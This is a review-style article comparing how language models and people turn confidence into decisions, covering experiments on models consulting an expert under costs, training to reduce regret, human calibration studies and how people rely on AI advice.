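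Confidence affected the choices of all seven models in the main experiment, which asked for help more often when they were less confident. But they took little account of what the help was worth. When consulting carried no penalty and the expert's accuracy rose from 60% to 95%, the share of questions on which they asked for help should have risen by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6. A waiting penalty of 0.1 raised the share by at least 12 percentage points in four models. Five models also asked more often when they were merely told that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, which carried no penalty.

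This is hard to explain by a habit of answering, which might account for the models in RiskEval that wouldn't abstain, because here the models passed up the chance to answer for themselves. They had trouble partly because they had to work out what each option was worth. In purely numerical versions of the choice, all seven models were good at telling which of two numbers was larger. But when they had to work from accuracies and costs, they chose the better option only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, and always making the same choice would have scored 50%. When the prompt gave the expected score of each option, they chose correctly 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

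Putting the expected scores into the question prompt wasn't a good solution, because it made the models worse at answering. In three models tested on science questions with the original wording, a table of scores lowered the accuracy of their own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points. Unrelated text of the same length had a much smaller effect.

An external rule avoided this problem. In a separate experiment, eight models could either answer each trivia question or consult a larger model that was right about 64% of the time. A program that compared each model's recalibrated stated confidence with the value of consulting earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the model's own choices. The program did equally well using only the model's average accuracy, so the stated confidence on individual questions added nothing. Its advantage came from taking costs into account. One model,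 Gemma 4 E4B, gave the same confidence on every question.

### A rule for seeking help, or a habit of going it alone?

You et al. then trained three of the models to make better choices, using 800 questions and varying the expert's accuracy, the fee and the waiting cost. They measured success by regret, which is how much less the chosen option is worth than the better one. The model's own answer is worth its confidence before training, and a consultation is worth the expert's accuracy minus the fee and the waiting cost. In the example with 70% confidence and a consultation worth 0.5 points, asking for help has a regret of 0.2. With a waiting cost of 1.5, consulting the same expert would be worth −0.7 points and the regret would be 1.4.

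Three training methods all worked about as intended on new questions. One directly increased the expected score while discouraging changes to the model's answers. Another trained the model to reproduce the better choice in each case. The third made the training target less definite when the two options were close in value. Across the three methods, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from between 0.100 and 0.129 points per question to between 0.016 and 0.041.

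The training changed the choices but barely changed the numbers. Accuracy without the option of help changed by at most 1 percentage point, and calibration error by at most 0.034. Damani and colleagues instead trained the numbers.

Two control experiments with Qwen3-4B suggest that much of the improvement came from a shift in the model's choices that depended little on the costs. In one, the waiting cost never varied during training. In the other, the prompt displayed the accuracy and costs from a different example, so the model could not learn how they related to the right choice. Regret still fell by 51% and 56%, respectively, compared with 80% for the same method with normal training. After the control training, the model seldom changed its choice on a question when the terms changed. So a model that had learned little or nothing about responding to costs could still achieve about two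 thirds of the reduction in regret.

The normally trained models did learn to respond to them, but imperfectly. You et al. gave the models sets of three prompts in which the accuracy and costs differed but the expected score from consulting was the same. A model following the rule would make the same choice in all three. The models' choices differed within 5% to 10% of these sets before training and within 11% to 31% afterwards.

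A model that ignores the terms can easily be consistent, so the extra inconsistency after training is not necessarily a step backwards. The two controls were inconsistent in fewer than 1% of the sets. The untrained models were also fairly rigid, and training made their choices more sensitive to the value of consulting. However, the extra inconsistency shows that the trained models still reacted to how the accuracy and costs made up that value, when only the total should matter.

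All three models also had less regret with new combinations of accuracy and cost, and with prompts that described the cost as a wait. At higher waiting costs of 0.4 to 0.7 points, regret fell for Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E4B but rose by 0.031 to 0.095 for SmolLM3-3B. These decreases are weak evidence that the models learned a rule, because a model that stops asking for help will do well at such high costs. Regret also fell by 0.217 and 0.187 in the two Qwen3-4B controls, compared with 0.067 to 0.198 in the normally trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E4B.

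Moving the deduction to the model's own answers is a better test, because it penalizes a habit of answering alone. Regret rose by 0.152 and 0.096 in the two controls, as it would if they had learned that habit. For the normally trained SmolLM3-3B, regret fell by 0.177 to 0.205, whether the deduction applied to all of its own answers or only to wrong ones. That model had therefore learned something about comparing the two options, even though it had failed at higher waiting costs. The transfer tests used waiting costs of at most 0.7, so they don't show whether training stops models from asking for help when doing so guarantees a loss.

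## Do people act on their confidence, and how do they differ from models?

There is good evidence that people use their confidence when they decide whether to answer a question. Researchers have also found ways to make people's confidence more accurate, but most of the training experiments measure only the confidence people report, not whether they then make different choices.

### Withholding answers at a price

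Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, gave 71 students a 60-question general-knowledge test. Some students had to produce the answers (recall), while others chose from five options (recognition). They first had to answer every question and rate the chance that each answer was right. They then took the same test again but could leave questions blank without penalty.

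In the second phase, both groups gained one shekel for each right answer. One group lost one shekel for each wrong answer and the other lost ten, so the confidence thresholds that maximize expected winnings are 0.50 and 0.91, respectively. For each student, Koriat and Goldsmith found the confidence threshold that best separated the answers the student gave from those the student withheld.

| Test and penalty | Average threshold | Answers given, out of 60 | Accuracy of answers given |
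|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, penalty 1 | 0.50 | 29.5 | 76.4% |
| Recall, penalty 10 | 0.80 | 25.6 | 88.1% |
| Recognition, penalty 1 | 0.71 | 32.2 | 84.4% |
| Recognition, penalty 10 | 0.88 | 28.3 | 91.1% |

Across both kinds of test, the larger penalty raised the average threshold from 0.61 to 0.84. The students responded to the stakes, but less than the payoffs warranted. They had been promised that they would not have to pay out of their own pocket, which may explain part of the shortfall. A student whose errors had already wiped out the winnings had nothing more to lose, so the best threshold was probably below 0.91. In the recall group with the larger penalty, students gave about 23 right answers and two or three wrong ones on average, which would have left them slightly worse off than if they had answered nothing.

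The threshold rose a lot, but students gave only about four fewer answers. Raising a threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 affects only answers rated between those values, and 58% of the recall ratings were at the very top or bottom of the scale.

The fitted thresholds correctly classified 92% of the students' choices. This is a generous test, since a student who rates nearly everything 0% or 100% will fit almost any threshold. It also uses each student's own threshold instead of the best one, as Barkan and colleagues did with their coding contracts. The two penalties were tested on different groups of students, who were also paid differently. The group with the smaller penalty earned money on 15 random questions, and the other group on every answer they gave.

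### Following confidence that carries little information

Students might withhold answers because they don't know them, rather than because they lack confidence. Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment addressed this by including deceptive questions. For example, many people confidently say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Thirty students answered a mix of 30 deceptive, 30 standard and 30 very difficult questions. The penalty for a wrong answer was 1.

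On the deceptive questions, the students' average confidence was 32%, but only 12% of their answers were right. Their confidence was also only weakly related to correctness, with a rank correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.90 on the standard questions. Yet the correlation between confidence and giving the answer was 0.88 on the deceptive questions and 0.95 on the standard ones. The average thresholds were also similar, at 0.63 and 0.68.

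So the students relied on their confidence almost as heavily when it was nearly useless. This counts against the idea that confidence and choices agree only because both follow actual knowledge. It doesn't prove that the rating caused the choice, because both could come from the same feeling of knowing.

Half of the students chose which answers to give before rating any of them, and their choices followed their confidence in much the same way. The link between confidence and choice therefore doesn't depend on having just written down a confidence rating, although students who rated first used a higher threshold on the deceptive questions.

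The decision–truth gap in Kumaran's study of models also appears in people. In Koriat and Goldsmith's first experiment, confidence correlated more strongly with giving an answer than with being right (0.97 against 0.87 for recall, and 0.93 against 0.68 for recognition). Their explanation is that people can't directly tell whether they are right, so they have no better guide than their confidence.

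### Best replies to a stated belief

People are less consistent when they act on beliefs about someone else. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008), in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, had people play 14 two-player games in which each player chose one of three actions. Players also stated how likely they thought their opponent was to choose each action. Those probabilities and the payoffs determine the player's best reply, which is the action with the highest expected payoff.

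Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004) report in a working paper that players failed to choose the best reply to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, a later review by Wolff and Folli (2024), puts these players' rate of best replies at 52%, or 59% when they stated their beliefs first. Choosing at random would produce a best reply a third of the time. The other six studies in the review found rates between 56% and 89%. The highest rate came from games with only two actions, where random choice would be right half the time.

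Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker think that people see a game differently when they state their beliefs than when they choose an action. Players seem to consider the opponent's incentives more carefully when stating beliefs. Asking players for their beliefs mostly had no significant effect on their later choices.

Wolff and Folli have another explanation, which is that people who are unsure don't have one fixed belief to act on. In their model, a person has a range of possible probabilities in mind and draws one of them each time the belief is needed. The stated belief and the choice can then come from different draws. Suppose someone's estimates of an event are above 50% three quarters of the time and below it the rest. If the person makes one draw for the report and another for a bet at even odds, the two will agree only

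0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%

of the time, though each is reasonable given the draw behind it.

Wolff and Folli developed this model to explain a puzzling result. They had asked 55 people to choose one of four boxes in each of 24 rounds. A participant won €7 in a round by choosing a different box from a randomly drawn participant in an earlier experiment, so the best choice was the box they thought that person was least likely to have chosen. Participants chose that box about 68% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Wolff and Folli had expected participants to choose it more often when they saw more of the earlier choices, but showing them up to 360 made no difference on average. Their explanation is that information supporting a person's first guess makes the belief firmer, while contradictory information can make the person less certain, and that the two effects cancelled out.

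They then tested the model with a second experiment, in which they asked people for the same belief again after seven seconds. People often gave different probabilities, although they had learned nothing new. This is direct evidence that the reports vary, which ordinary errors in choosing can't explain. This variation may not account for all the inconsistency, since Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker still rejected consistency using a statistical model that allowed for noise.

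Smolin and Wilder found that models' probabilities for the same case similarly varied from one piece of reasoning to the next. If people are inconsistent because they form a new probability each time they think about a question, having them apply the one they already wrote down should help.

### Better calibration or better discrimination

In 1980, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tried to improve people's calibration with intensive training. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) describes 11 sessions, each with 200 general-knowledge questions that had two possible answers. After each session, an experimenter spent five to ten minutes going through a graph of the participant's calibration and several scores. Calibration clearly improved, mostly after the first round of feedback, but discrimination didn't. The study measured the probabilities people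 gave but didn't test what they would do with them.

Stone and Opel tested whether calibration and discrimination need different training. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two named periods. The students judged 100 slides before training and 100 afterwards, half of them hard and half easy.

One group saw graphs of their own calibration and received a few minutes of individual advice, particularly to avoid extreme probabilities where appropriate. Another group heard a 30-minute lecture on art history, and a control group did an unrelated task. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points. The discrimination score measures how much outcomes differ between the probability levels a student uses, and higher is better.

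| Training and slides | Overconfidence, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration feedback, hard | 18.8 → 10.6 | 0.048 → 0.039 |
| Calibration feedback, easy | 4.2 → −2.2 | 0.106 → 0.116 |
| Art lecture, hard | 17.6 → 18.4 | 0.054 → 0.092 |
| Art lecture, easy | 4.1 → 11.2 | 0.109 → 0.141 |
| None, hard | 18.8 → 16.8 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| None, easy | 4.9 → 2.3 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

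Calibration feedback reduced overconfidence without improving discrimination. The lecture improved discrimination on the hard slides but made students more overconfident on the easy ones, where their accuracy rose by about 7 percentage points and their confidence by twice as much.

The advice seems to have made students generally more cautious. Their average confidence fell by about 6 points on the hard slides and 4 on the easy ones, where it had needed little correction and ended up slightly too low. The drop was still an improvement overall because most of their overconfidence had been on the hard slides.

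This training combined feedback with a strategy for reporting probabilities, not for making decisions. The training would change decisions only if people kept their old thresholds. Suppose a student withholds any answer she is less than 80% confident in, and training leads her to rate some answers at 75% that she would once have rated at 85%. If she keeps that threshold, she will now withhold them. But if training has only changed the number she attaches to the same feeling, she may lower her threshold too and give the same answers as before.

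Moore and colleagues (2017) found that training also reduced overconfidence among forecasters in a three-year geopolitical tournament. The forecasters learned about probabilistic reasoning and received scores as events were resolved. The researchers again measured probabilities rather than decisions based on them.

### Points for accurate confidence

*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence that training carries over to other tasks. In the study, 61 people judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They made 2,160 of these judgments over eight sessions and received points after every 27. The experimental group earned points for accurate confidence, and the control group earned them for telling apart images that were closer in brightness.

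Carpenter and colleagues converted the four ratings to probabilities *q* of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, they scored each judgment as

1 − (y − q)².

This uses the same squared error that Damani and colleagues subtracted from their model's reward. The researchers kept adjusting the difficulty to keep participants' accuracy at about 75%, so better confidence scores couldn't come from better answers.

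The experimental group's calibration improved, while the control group's got worse. The improvement carried over to untrained images and to a memory test in which participants had to recognize words or shapes they had seen before. The final session gave no feedback and took place at least a day after the last training session, so participants had retained what they learned.

Much of people's improvement in score could have come from giving higher ratings. At 75% accuracy, someone who always gives a 2 scores 0.64 on average and someone who always gives a 3 scores 0.81, though neither is telling right answers from wrong ones. Confidence did jump in the first training session. Giving higher ratings would also raise scores on the memory tests, because the researchers adjusted the difficulty of one of them to produce a similar accuracy.

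This can't explain everything, because the experimental group also gradually got better at separating right answers from wrong ones over the eight sessions. In simulations, merely raising all the ratings made the measure of this ability worse. It is well established that the gain in the overall score carried over to memory, but the evidence was inconclusive on whether the gain in separating right answers from wrong ones, which reflects better insight, did too.

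Carpenter and colleagues didn't test whether the training changed any decision. Getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones should help people decide which answers to withhold or check, but participants had to answer every question and only rated their confidence in their answers.

### Half an hour of costly mistakes

Dargnies and Hollard (2009) came closer to training decisions in *Incentives to learn calibration*. They note that badly calibrated people lose money in experimental markets, and they wanted to know whether people would improve their calibration if poor calibration cost them money. They trained 53 people in Paris for half an hour and compared them with 34 untrained people.

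The training task had 20 questions with numerical answers. For each one, the experimenters gave a wide range that was certain to contain the answer, and participants chose an interval inside it. They started with 2,000 units of experimental money (€20), with 100 at stake on each question. They lost all 100 if their interval missed the answer. Otherwise, they lost a share of the 100 equal to the interval's width divided by the width of the full range, so an interval covering a fifth of the range cost 20 units.

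After each question, participants saw everyone's intervals ranked by width, the payoff for each, and a ranking of the scores. This feedback showed them which strategies had scored well as well as whether they had been right. Choosing an interval is a real decision here, because a wider interval is more likely to contain the answer but earns a lower payoff if it does.

The final test dropped these payoffs. For each of ten new questions, both groups gave intervals that they thought had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of containing the answer. They then estimated how many answers their intervals contained, and the experimenters paid them for these estimates. The test therefore measured how people express uncertainty, not whether they use it to make a decision.

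| Interval | Answers it should catch, out of 10 | Caught, no training | Caught, trained | Own estimate, no training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2.03 | 2.40 | 3.47 |
| 50% | 5 | 3.32 | 3.80 | 5.56 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.81 | 5.33 | 8.04 |

The trained group's intervals contained slightly more of the correct answers at every confidence level, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Even after training, the 90% intervals contained only about half of the answers. The 10% intervals were already too wide, and the trained group's were, if anything, wider. This would happen if training made people more cautious in general instead of teaching them what the three levels mean.

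Dargnies and Hollard's main conclusion is that the training helped men but not women. The evidence is weak. The men's improvement at the 90% level had a p-value of 0.089, above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the comparison involved only about 22 trained men and 14 untrained ones. Even a significant result for men and none for women wouldn't show that the two groups responded differently. In the regression that tested this directly, the difference between men and women was not significant at any of the three levels, with p-values from 0.38 to 0.78.

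The paper also cites the regression as evidence that training raised the chance of capturing the answer on almost every question. But the positive coefficients measure the effect on each question relative to the effect on the first, where the trained group did worse. When these coefficients are combined with the first-question effect, the average effect at the 90% level is close to zero for one sex and only modestly positive for the other, which is consistent with the small differences in the table.

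The training task may also have taught the wrong lesson for the test. Suppose a participant knows nothing beyond the full range, so that every value in it seems equally likely. An interval covering a fraction *w* of the range then has a probability *w* of catching the answer and keeps 100(1 − w) units if it does. The participant keeps

100w(1 − w)

units on average, which is highest when *w* is one half. The best interval therefore misses half the time. If the participant is instead sure that the answer lies in a particular quarter of the range, and thinks every value there equally likely, the best choice is to cover that whole quarter and never miss. Someone could learn to play this game perfectly without learning how wide a 90% interval should be.

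Testing both groups on new decisions would have been more informative. Dargnies and Hollard could have offered them bets on their answers, or a similar interval task with a different penalty for intervals that miss the answer. That would have shown whether the half hour changed how people act under uncertainty, even if it barely improved the intervals they report.

The study doesn't rule out short training. Dargnies and Hollard (2008) say in a working paper that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff needed 23 sessions to improve calibration substantially, but Stone and Opel describe that training as 11 sessions, with most of the benefit coming from the first. Stone and Opel's own training took less than an hour. The content of the feedback may matter more than its length, since both experiments showed people a graph of their calibration and explained it.

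### Marks that depend on certainty

Certainty-based marking makes confidence part of an exam decision. In the scheme that Tony Gardner-Medwin developed at University College London, students choose one of three levels of certainty for each answer. From lowest to highest certainty, a right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks and a wrong one scores 0, −2 or −6.

If a student's chance of being right is *p*, the average marks at the three levels are

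p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6.

The middle level gives a higher expected mark than the lowest when *p* is above two thirds, and the highest level gives a higher expected mark than the middle when *p* is above 80%. A student who is 75% sure should choose the middle level and expect 1 mark, compared with 0.75 at the highest level. Students have no reason to leave a question blank, because a wrong answer at the lowest level loses no marks.

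Students who practise with this scheme get both a rule for turning confidence into a choice and feedback on how well their choices score, a combination the training experiments above lack. But a student could get high marks by learning where two particular cut-offs lie, without learning a general rule. Similarly, the models that Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues trained and tested on the same five cost ratios could have learned only the cut-offs for those ratios. Changing the marking scheme after practice, so that the cut-offs move, would show whether a student had learned the general rule.

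### People and models on the same tasks

Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) compared people with four families of chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini (earlier called Bard), Sonnet and Haiku. The tasks included answering trivia questions, predicting the results of American football games and the Academy Awards, and identifying hand-drawn sketches, according to Bittel's account of the study for Carnegie Mellon University, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. People and models estimated beforehand how well they would do, and afterwards how well they had done.

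People and models were both overconfident beforehand. Afterwards, people tended to lower their estimates, though not far enough, while the models tended, if anything, to raise theirs. In the starkest case, Gemini predicted that it would identify an average of 10.03 out of 20 sketches, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

This difference is measured, because people and models did the same kinds of task and answered the same kinds of question about them. It concerns only estimates, since the account describes no choice about whether to answer. Nor does it mean that models can't learn from failure, as some models in the contract experiment became more selective after seeing which of their programs had failed. Cash's participants instead had to judge from doing the task, which requires noticing one's own difficulty.

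A model may also become more confident because it can see its own answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues found that showing Gemma its first answer raised its confidence in that answer. If the chatbots made their second estimates with their answers still in the conversation, the same effect could have contributed to their confidence.

Cash and colleagues collected their data over two years from successive versions of the chatbots, so the result doesn't depend on a single version. But those versions are now well behind the strongest models, and Gemini's failure on the sketches may reflect its ability to read drawings at the time as much as its confidence.

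*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the confidence of Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o was less sensitive to difficulty than people's is. The human pattern comes from earlier psychology research, so the difference is inferred.

That research describes a hard–easy effect, in which people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. This suggests that their confidence changes too little with difficulty. For example, someone who always reported 75% confidence would be overconfident by 15 points on questions they got right 60% of the time, and underconfident by 15 points on ones they got right 90% of the time. So Xu and colleagues are claiming that models adjust their confidence for difficulty even less than people, who already adjust too little.

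They also asked models to answer as an expert, a layperson, or someone of a particular race, gender or age. The models' confidence changed in line with stereotypes, though their accuracy stayed the same. When the researchers asked for confidence first and the answer separately, overconfidence fell and the models became more sensitive to difficulty. The models' insensitivity to difficulty therefore depends partly on how researchers ask for confidence.

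### Comparisons across different experiments

Koriat and Goldsmith's students faced the same penalties for a wrong answer, 1 and 10, as the models in RiskEval. The students left about half of the questions blank and used a higher threshold when the penalty was larger. The models answered nearly everything at both penalties. This suggests that people respond more readily to penalties for errors, but the experiments differ in too many ways to measure by how much. The students stood to win real money, were taking the test for a second time, and could skip a question by leaving it blank. RiskEval's models saw each question once, in a prompt that asked for their "best answer".

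The contrast between people and models also depends on the model. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of its questions in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, which offered no payoffs, and GPT-5.6 Terra adjusted its threshold to the terms of a bet. People don't always make good use of payoffs either. In the games that Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker studied, they often failed to choose the best reply to their own beliefs.

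Learning is even harder to compare. Carpenter and colleagues' participants kept their gains for at least a day after training, whereas the models in the contract experiment kept theirs for only one conversation. Damani and colleagues' experiment is a better counterpart because it trained a model's weights. Steyvers and Peters list the ability to improve confidence through training as one of the similarities between people and models.

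People may learn from less feedback than models do. Carpenter and colleagues' participants received 80 scores over 2,160 judgments, while Damani and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 questions. But the tasks differed. The participants chose among four ratings and had a lifetime of practice at judging their own certainty, while the model was learning to write a probability for questions that combined several facts. Neither experiment tested how little training would be enough.

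It is also unclear whether people's gains are more general than models'. Models trained to report their confidence improved on some new subjects, but lost nearly all of the gain when researchers asked for confidence in a different form. Carpenter and colleagues' participants improved on a new kind of task, but they always rated their confidence on the same four-point scale after choosing between two images, so the study did not test whether their gains would carry over to a different form.

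A direct comparison could use Koriat and Goldsmith's design with both people and models. Both would answer the same new questions, rate their confidence, and choose which answers to submit at penalties of 1 and 10 for wrong answers. Some people would then receive calibration training, and copies of the models would be fine-tuned on the same feedback. Repeating the choices a day later for people, and in a new conversation for models, would show whether the effect of training lasted. Testing them at a penalty not used in training or the first test would show whether they had learned to act on their confidence or only to be more careful.

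## Does work on confidence change how people rely on AI advice?

When people get advice from an AI system, they have to weigh their confidence in their own answer against the confidence the system shows in its advice. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and the system is 80% sure that it is no. If both numbers are calibrated, the person should stick with yes. But if this person is right only 60% of the time when they feel 95% sure, yes has just a 27% chance of being right, and they should take the advice. (This is the same use of Bayes' rule as for Gemma's advisers. It assumes that yes and no are equally likely at the outset and that the person and the system make independent mistakes.)

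Researchers have tried to improve how people decide whether to follow AI advice, both by changing their confidence in themselves and by changing the confidence the AI displays. They call following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

### Training people's confidence in themselves

In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) had people use a few facts about someone, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. In their first experiment, 94 people made 20 predictions and rated their confidence in each from 50% to 100%. They then saw an AI system's prediction and gave a final answer. People with larger calibration errors had higher scores for both over-reliance (a correlation of 0.34) and under-reliance (0.40).

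These correlations may mostly reflect skill. Ma and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of wrong advice after which the final answer was wrong, and under-reliance as the share of right advice after which it was wrong. The AI system was right in 15 of the 20 cases, so

share of final answers wrong = 0.75 × under-reliance + 0.25 × over-reliance.

Someone who ignored the AI system would still improve on at least one of these measures by getting better at predicting incomes. People who predict badly also tend to have larger calibration errors, because their confidence can't go below 50%.

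The second experiment left out the AI system and compared three ways of improving calibration. It had 241 participants, including a control group.

| Method | What people did | Accuracy, compared with control | Calibration, compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Named facts that favoured the other answer, and the likeliest reason for being wrong, before rating their confidence | Better | Better |
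| Betting | Staked up to 10 coins on each prediction before rating their confidence | Better | No clear difference |
| Feedback | Made 20 practice predictions, seeing the right answers and a graph of their own calibration | Better | Better |

Ma and colleagues suggest that betting failed to improve calibration because the coins were worth too little. At 200 coins to the dollar, the largest bet, 10 coins, was worth 5 cents. The payoff structure may also have contributed. A bet of *b* coins at confidence *p* wins *b*(2*p* − 1) coins on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 50%. The best bet was therefore 10 coins at both 55% and 95% confidence, so people had no reason to tell the two apart.

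People were poor judges of whether these methods had worked. The control group had the worst calibration, but its members were more likely to call their confidence appropriate than people who had considered the opposite or received feedback.

### Following the more confident party

In the third experiment, Ma and colleagues gave 57 people the feedback session and compared them with 60 who didn't get it. Both groups then made predictions with advice from the AI system, which displayed its confidence. The feedback improved calibration, and people who got it sided more often with whichever was more confident when they and the system disagreed. Their under-reliance fell and their final answers were more accurate, but their over-reliance didn't change significantly.

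The gain in accuracy probably came largely from people making better predictions on their own rather than using the advice better. People who had received feedback were right 78% of the time before seeing any advice, compared with 75% for the AI system, and the advice didn't significantly improve their accuracy. The feedback session had also given them 20 extra examples with the right answers, so they had more practice at the task.

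A stricter measure counts only cases where the person and the AI system initially disagreed. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them must be right, so the measure shows how well people choose between their own answer and the system's. The two groups didn't differ significantly on this measure. The training changed which answers people chose, but there is no good evidence that it helped them choose the right ones.

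One reason is that following the more confident party works only when the AI system's confidence matches its correctness in that case. People who had received feedback made fewer errors than the control group when the system was confident and right or unsure and wrong, but more errors when it was confident and wrong or unsure and right.

Calibrating the AI system doesn't remove this problem. In the first experiment, whose set-up the third one followed, the system averaged 60% confidence on ten cases and got six right. It averaged 90% on the other ten and got nine right. The system was perfectly calibrated on each group, but it was still unsure and right six times, and confident and wrong once. Its confidence was misleading in these seven of the 20 cases, and users couldn't tell which cases they were.

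### Confidence and asking for advice

Ma and colleagues gave every participant advice, but chatbot users usually have to ask for it. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) studied whether people ask for advice. They had 200 people write plans for four events, including a dinner party and a staff retreat. For each event, participants could press a button to see advice that GPT-4 had written beforehand.

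People asked for advice on 81% of the events. They were more likely to ask if they were less confident in their own planning or more confident in the AI system. Among those who asked, the same two kinds of confidence predicted how closely their plans resembled the advice. But this experiment didn't change anyone's confidence, so it can't show that confidence caused the choice. For example, good planners may feel more confident and also need less help.

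The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. They had also removed an important step from each piece of advice to see whether people would check it. That step appeared in 30% of the plans people wrote without advice and in only 15% of the plans they wrote with it. The warning evidently didn't make most people look for gaps. But since everyone saw the warning, the experiment can't show whether people would have been even less careful without it.

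In a second experiment, Colombatto and colleagues removed more steps from the advice and randomly assigned 300 people to receive it or not. People who received the advice wrote more complete plans, covering 55.5% of the steps in a model answer compared with 43.5% for the others. But they included fewer of the steps the advice left out, 18% compared with 25%. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that advice can make people overlook things they would otherwise have thought of.

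The researchers also conclude that receiving advice raised people's confidence both in the AI system and in themselves. Average confidence in the AI system did rise, but average self-confidence was the same with and without advice (p = 0.999). Self-confidence after the task depended less on self-confidence before it when people received advice (a slope of 0.68, compared with 0.79 without advice). Since the averages were the same, the shallower slope means that advice left people who started out unsure somewhat surer than they would otherwise have been, and people who started out confident somewhat less sure. Advice had no significant lasting effect on either kind of confidence when people planned a later event without it.

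### Correcting the AI system's probabilities

Showing people an AI system's confidence doesn't by itself improve their decisions. In Ma and colleagues' first experiment, about half of the participants saw the system's confidence and the rest saw only its predictions. Those who saw it followed wrong advice less often but rejected correct advice more often, and they were no more accurate overall. They seem to have become more sceptical of the system's advice in general.

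Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people make better use of forecast probabilities when those probabilities are calibrated. In one task, 150 people saw the forecast chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and rated how likely they would be to approve a loan, before and after seeing the forecast chance of repayment. Everyone judged 20 cases and learned the outcome of each. Calibrating the forecasts reduced their expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans.

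They also tried correcting for how people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat a probability *p* as though it were

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ at 0.71, a value from a survey of Americans, a 90% chance feels like 79% and a 10% chance feels like 17%. Nizri and colleagues therefore displayed a more extreme number, so that what people perceived would be closer to the calibrated probability. Under their approximate formula, a calibrated 80% appears on the screen as 94%, and 20% appears as 13%. (Reversing *w* exactly would turn 80% into about 91%.)

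Calibration alone made little difference to how strongly each person's ratings correlated with the forecasts. Adding the correction to the calibrated forecasts significantly increased this correlation in both tasks. In the loan task, however, the correlation wasn't significantly higher than with the correction applied to uncalibrated forecasts.

People's stated trust didn't reflect these differences. They rated their trust in the system after every case, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the original, calibrated and corrected forecasts. Another group saw the same corrected numbers paired with random outcomes, which made the forecasts worthless. This group reported lower trust, and their actions followed the forecasts less closely.

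### Following a forecast and deciding well

The correlation that Nizri and colleagues used is a poor test of calibration. If every forecast were 10 percentage points too high and people's ratings stayed the same, the correlation wouldn't change, although the forecasts would be badly calibrated. The calibration method they chose also never reverses the order of two forecasts. So the small effect of calibration on the correlation doesn't show that calibration fails to help people decide.

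A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions either. In the loan task, the strongest approval (5) earned 10 cents if the borrower repaid and lost 10 cents otherwise, while a weaker approval (4) earned or lost 5 cents. If the chance of repayment is *p*, they pay on average

10(2p − 1) and 5(2p − 1) cents.

The best rating is therefore the strongest approval whenever *p* is above 50% and the strongest refusal whenever it is below 50%. This rule maximizes expected earnings, but the ratings of someone who followed it would track the forecasts less closely than those of someone who chose 4 at 70% and 5 at 95%. The average bonus was 31 cents out of a possible $2. Nizri and colleagues don't report the average bonus for each kind of forecast, so we can't tell whether the correction earned people more money.

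The benefit may also have little to do with prospect theory. The correction spreads the forecasts out, and people may find it easier to act on a gap between 13% and 94% than on one between 20% and 80%. Testing other ways of spreading out the same forecasts would show whether the particular formula matters.

### When displayed confidence is misleading

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, reports that misleading confidence had a large effect on people's choices. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. After answering, people saw advice from a simulated AI system, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half the puzzles.

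In this study, advice counted as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Calibrated advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 2 points for miscalibrated advice.

Most of the harm came from the system expressing low confidence in right advice. The researchers compared how often people kept a wrong answer after receiving right advice with how often they switched to the right answer. A ratio above 1 means they kept the wrong answer more often than they switched. The ratio was 0.54 for calibrated advice and 6.29 for miscalibrated advice. People who started with the right answer were also more likely to give it up for wrong advice when the system expressed high confidence.

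This comparison doesn't measure the benefit of calibrating a real AI system. In the "calibrated" cases, the label perfectly discriminated between right and wrong advice, and in the "miscalibrated" cases it always indicated the opposite of the truth. Any real system will produce both kinds of case, as Ma and colleagues' well-calibrated one did. The two sets also used different puzzles in a fixed order, which Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge could have affected the results.

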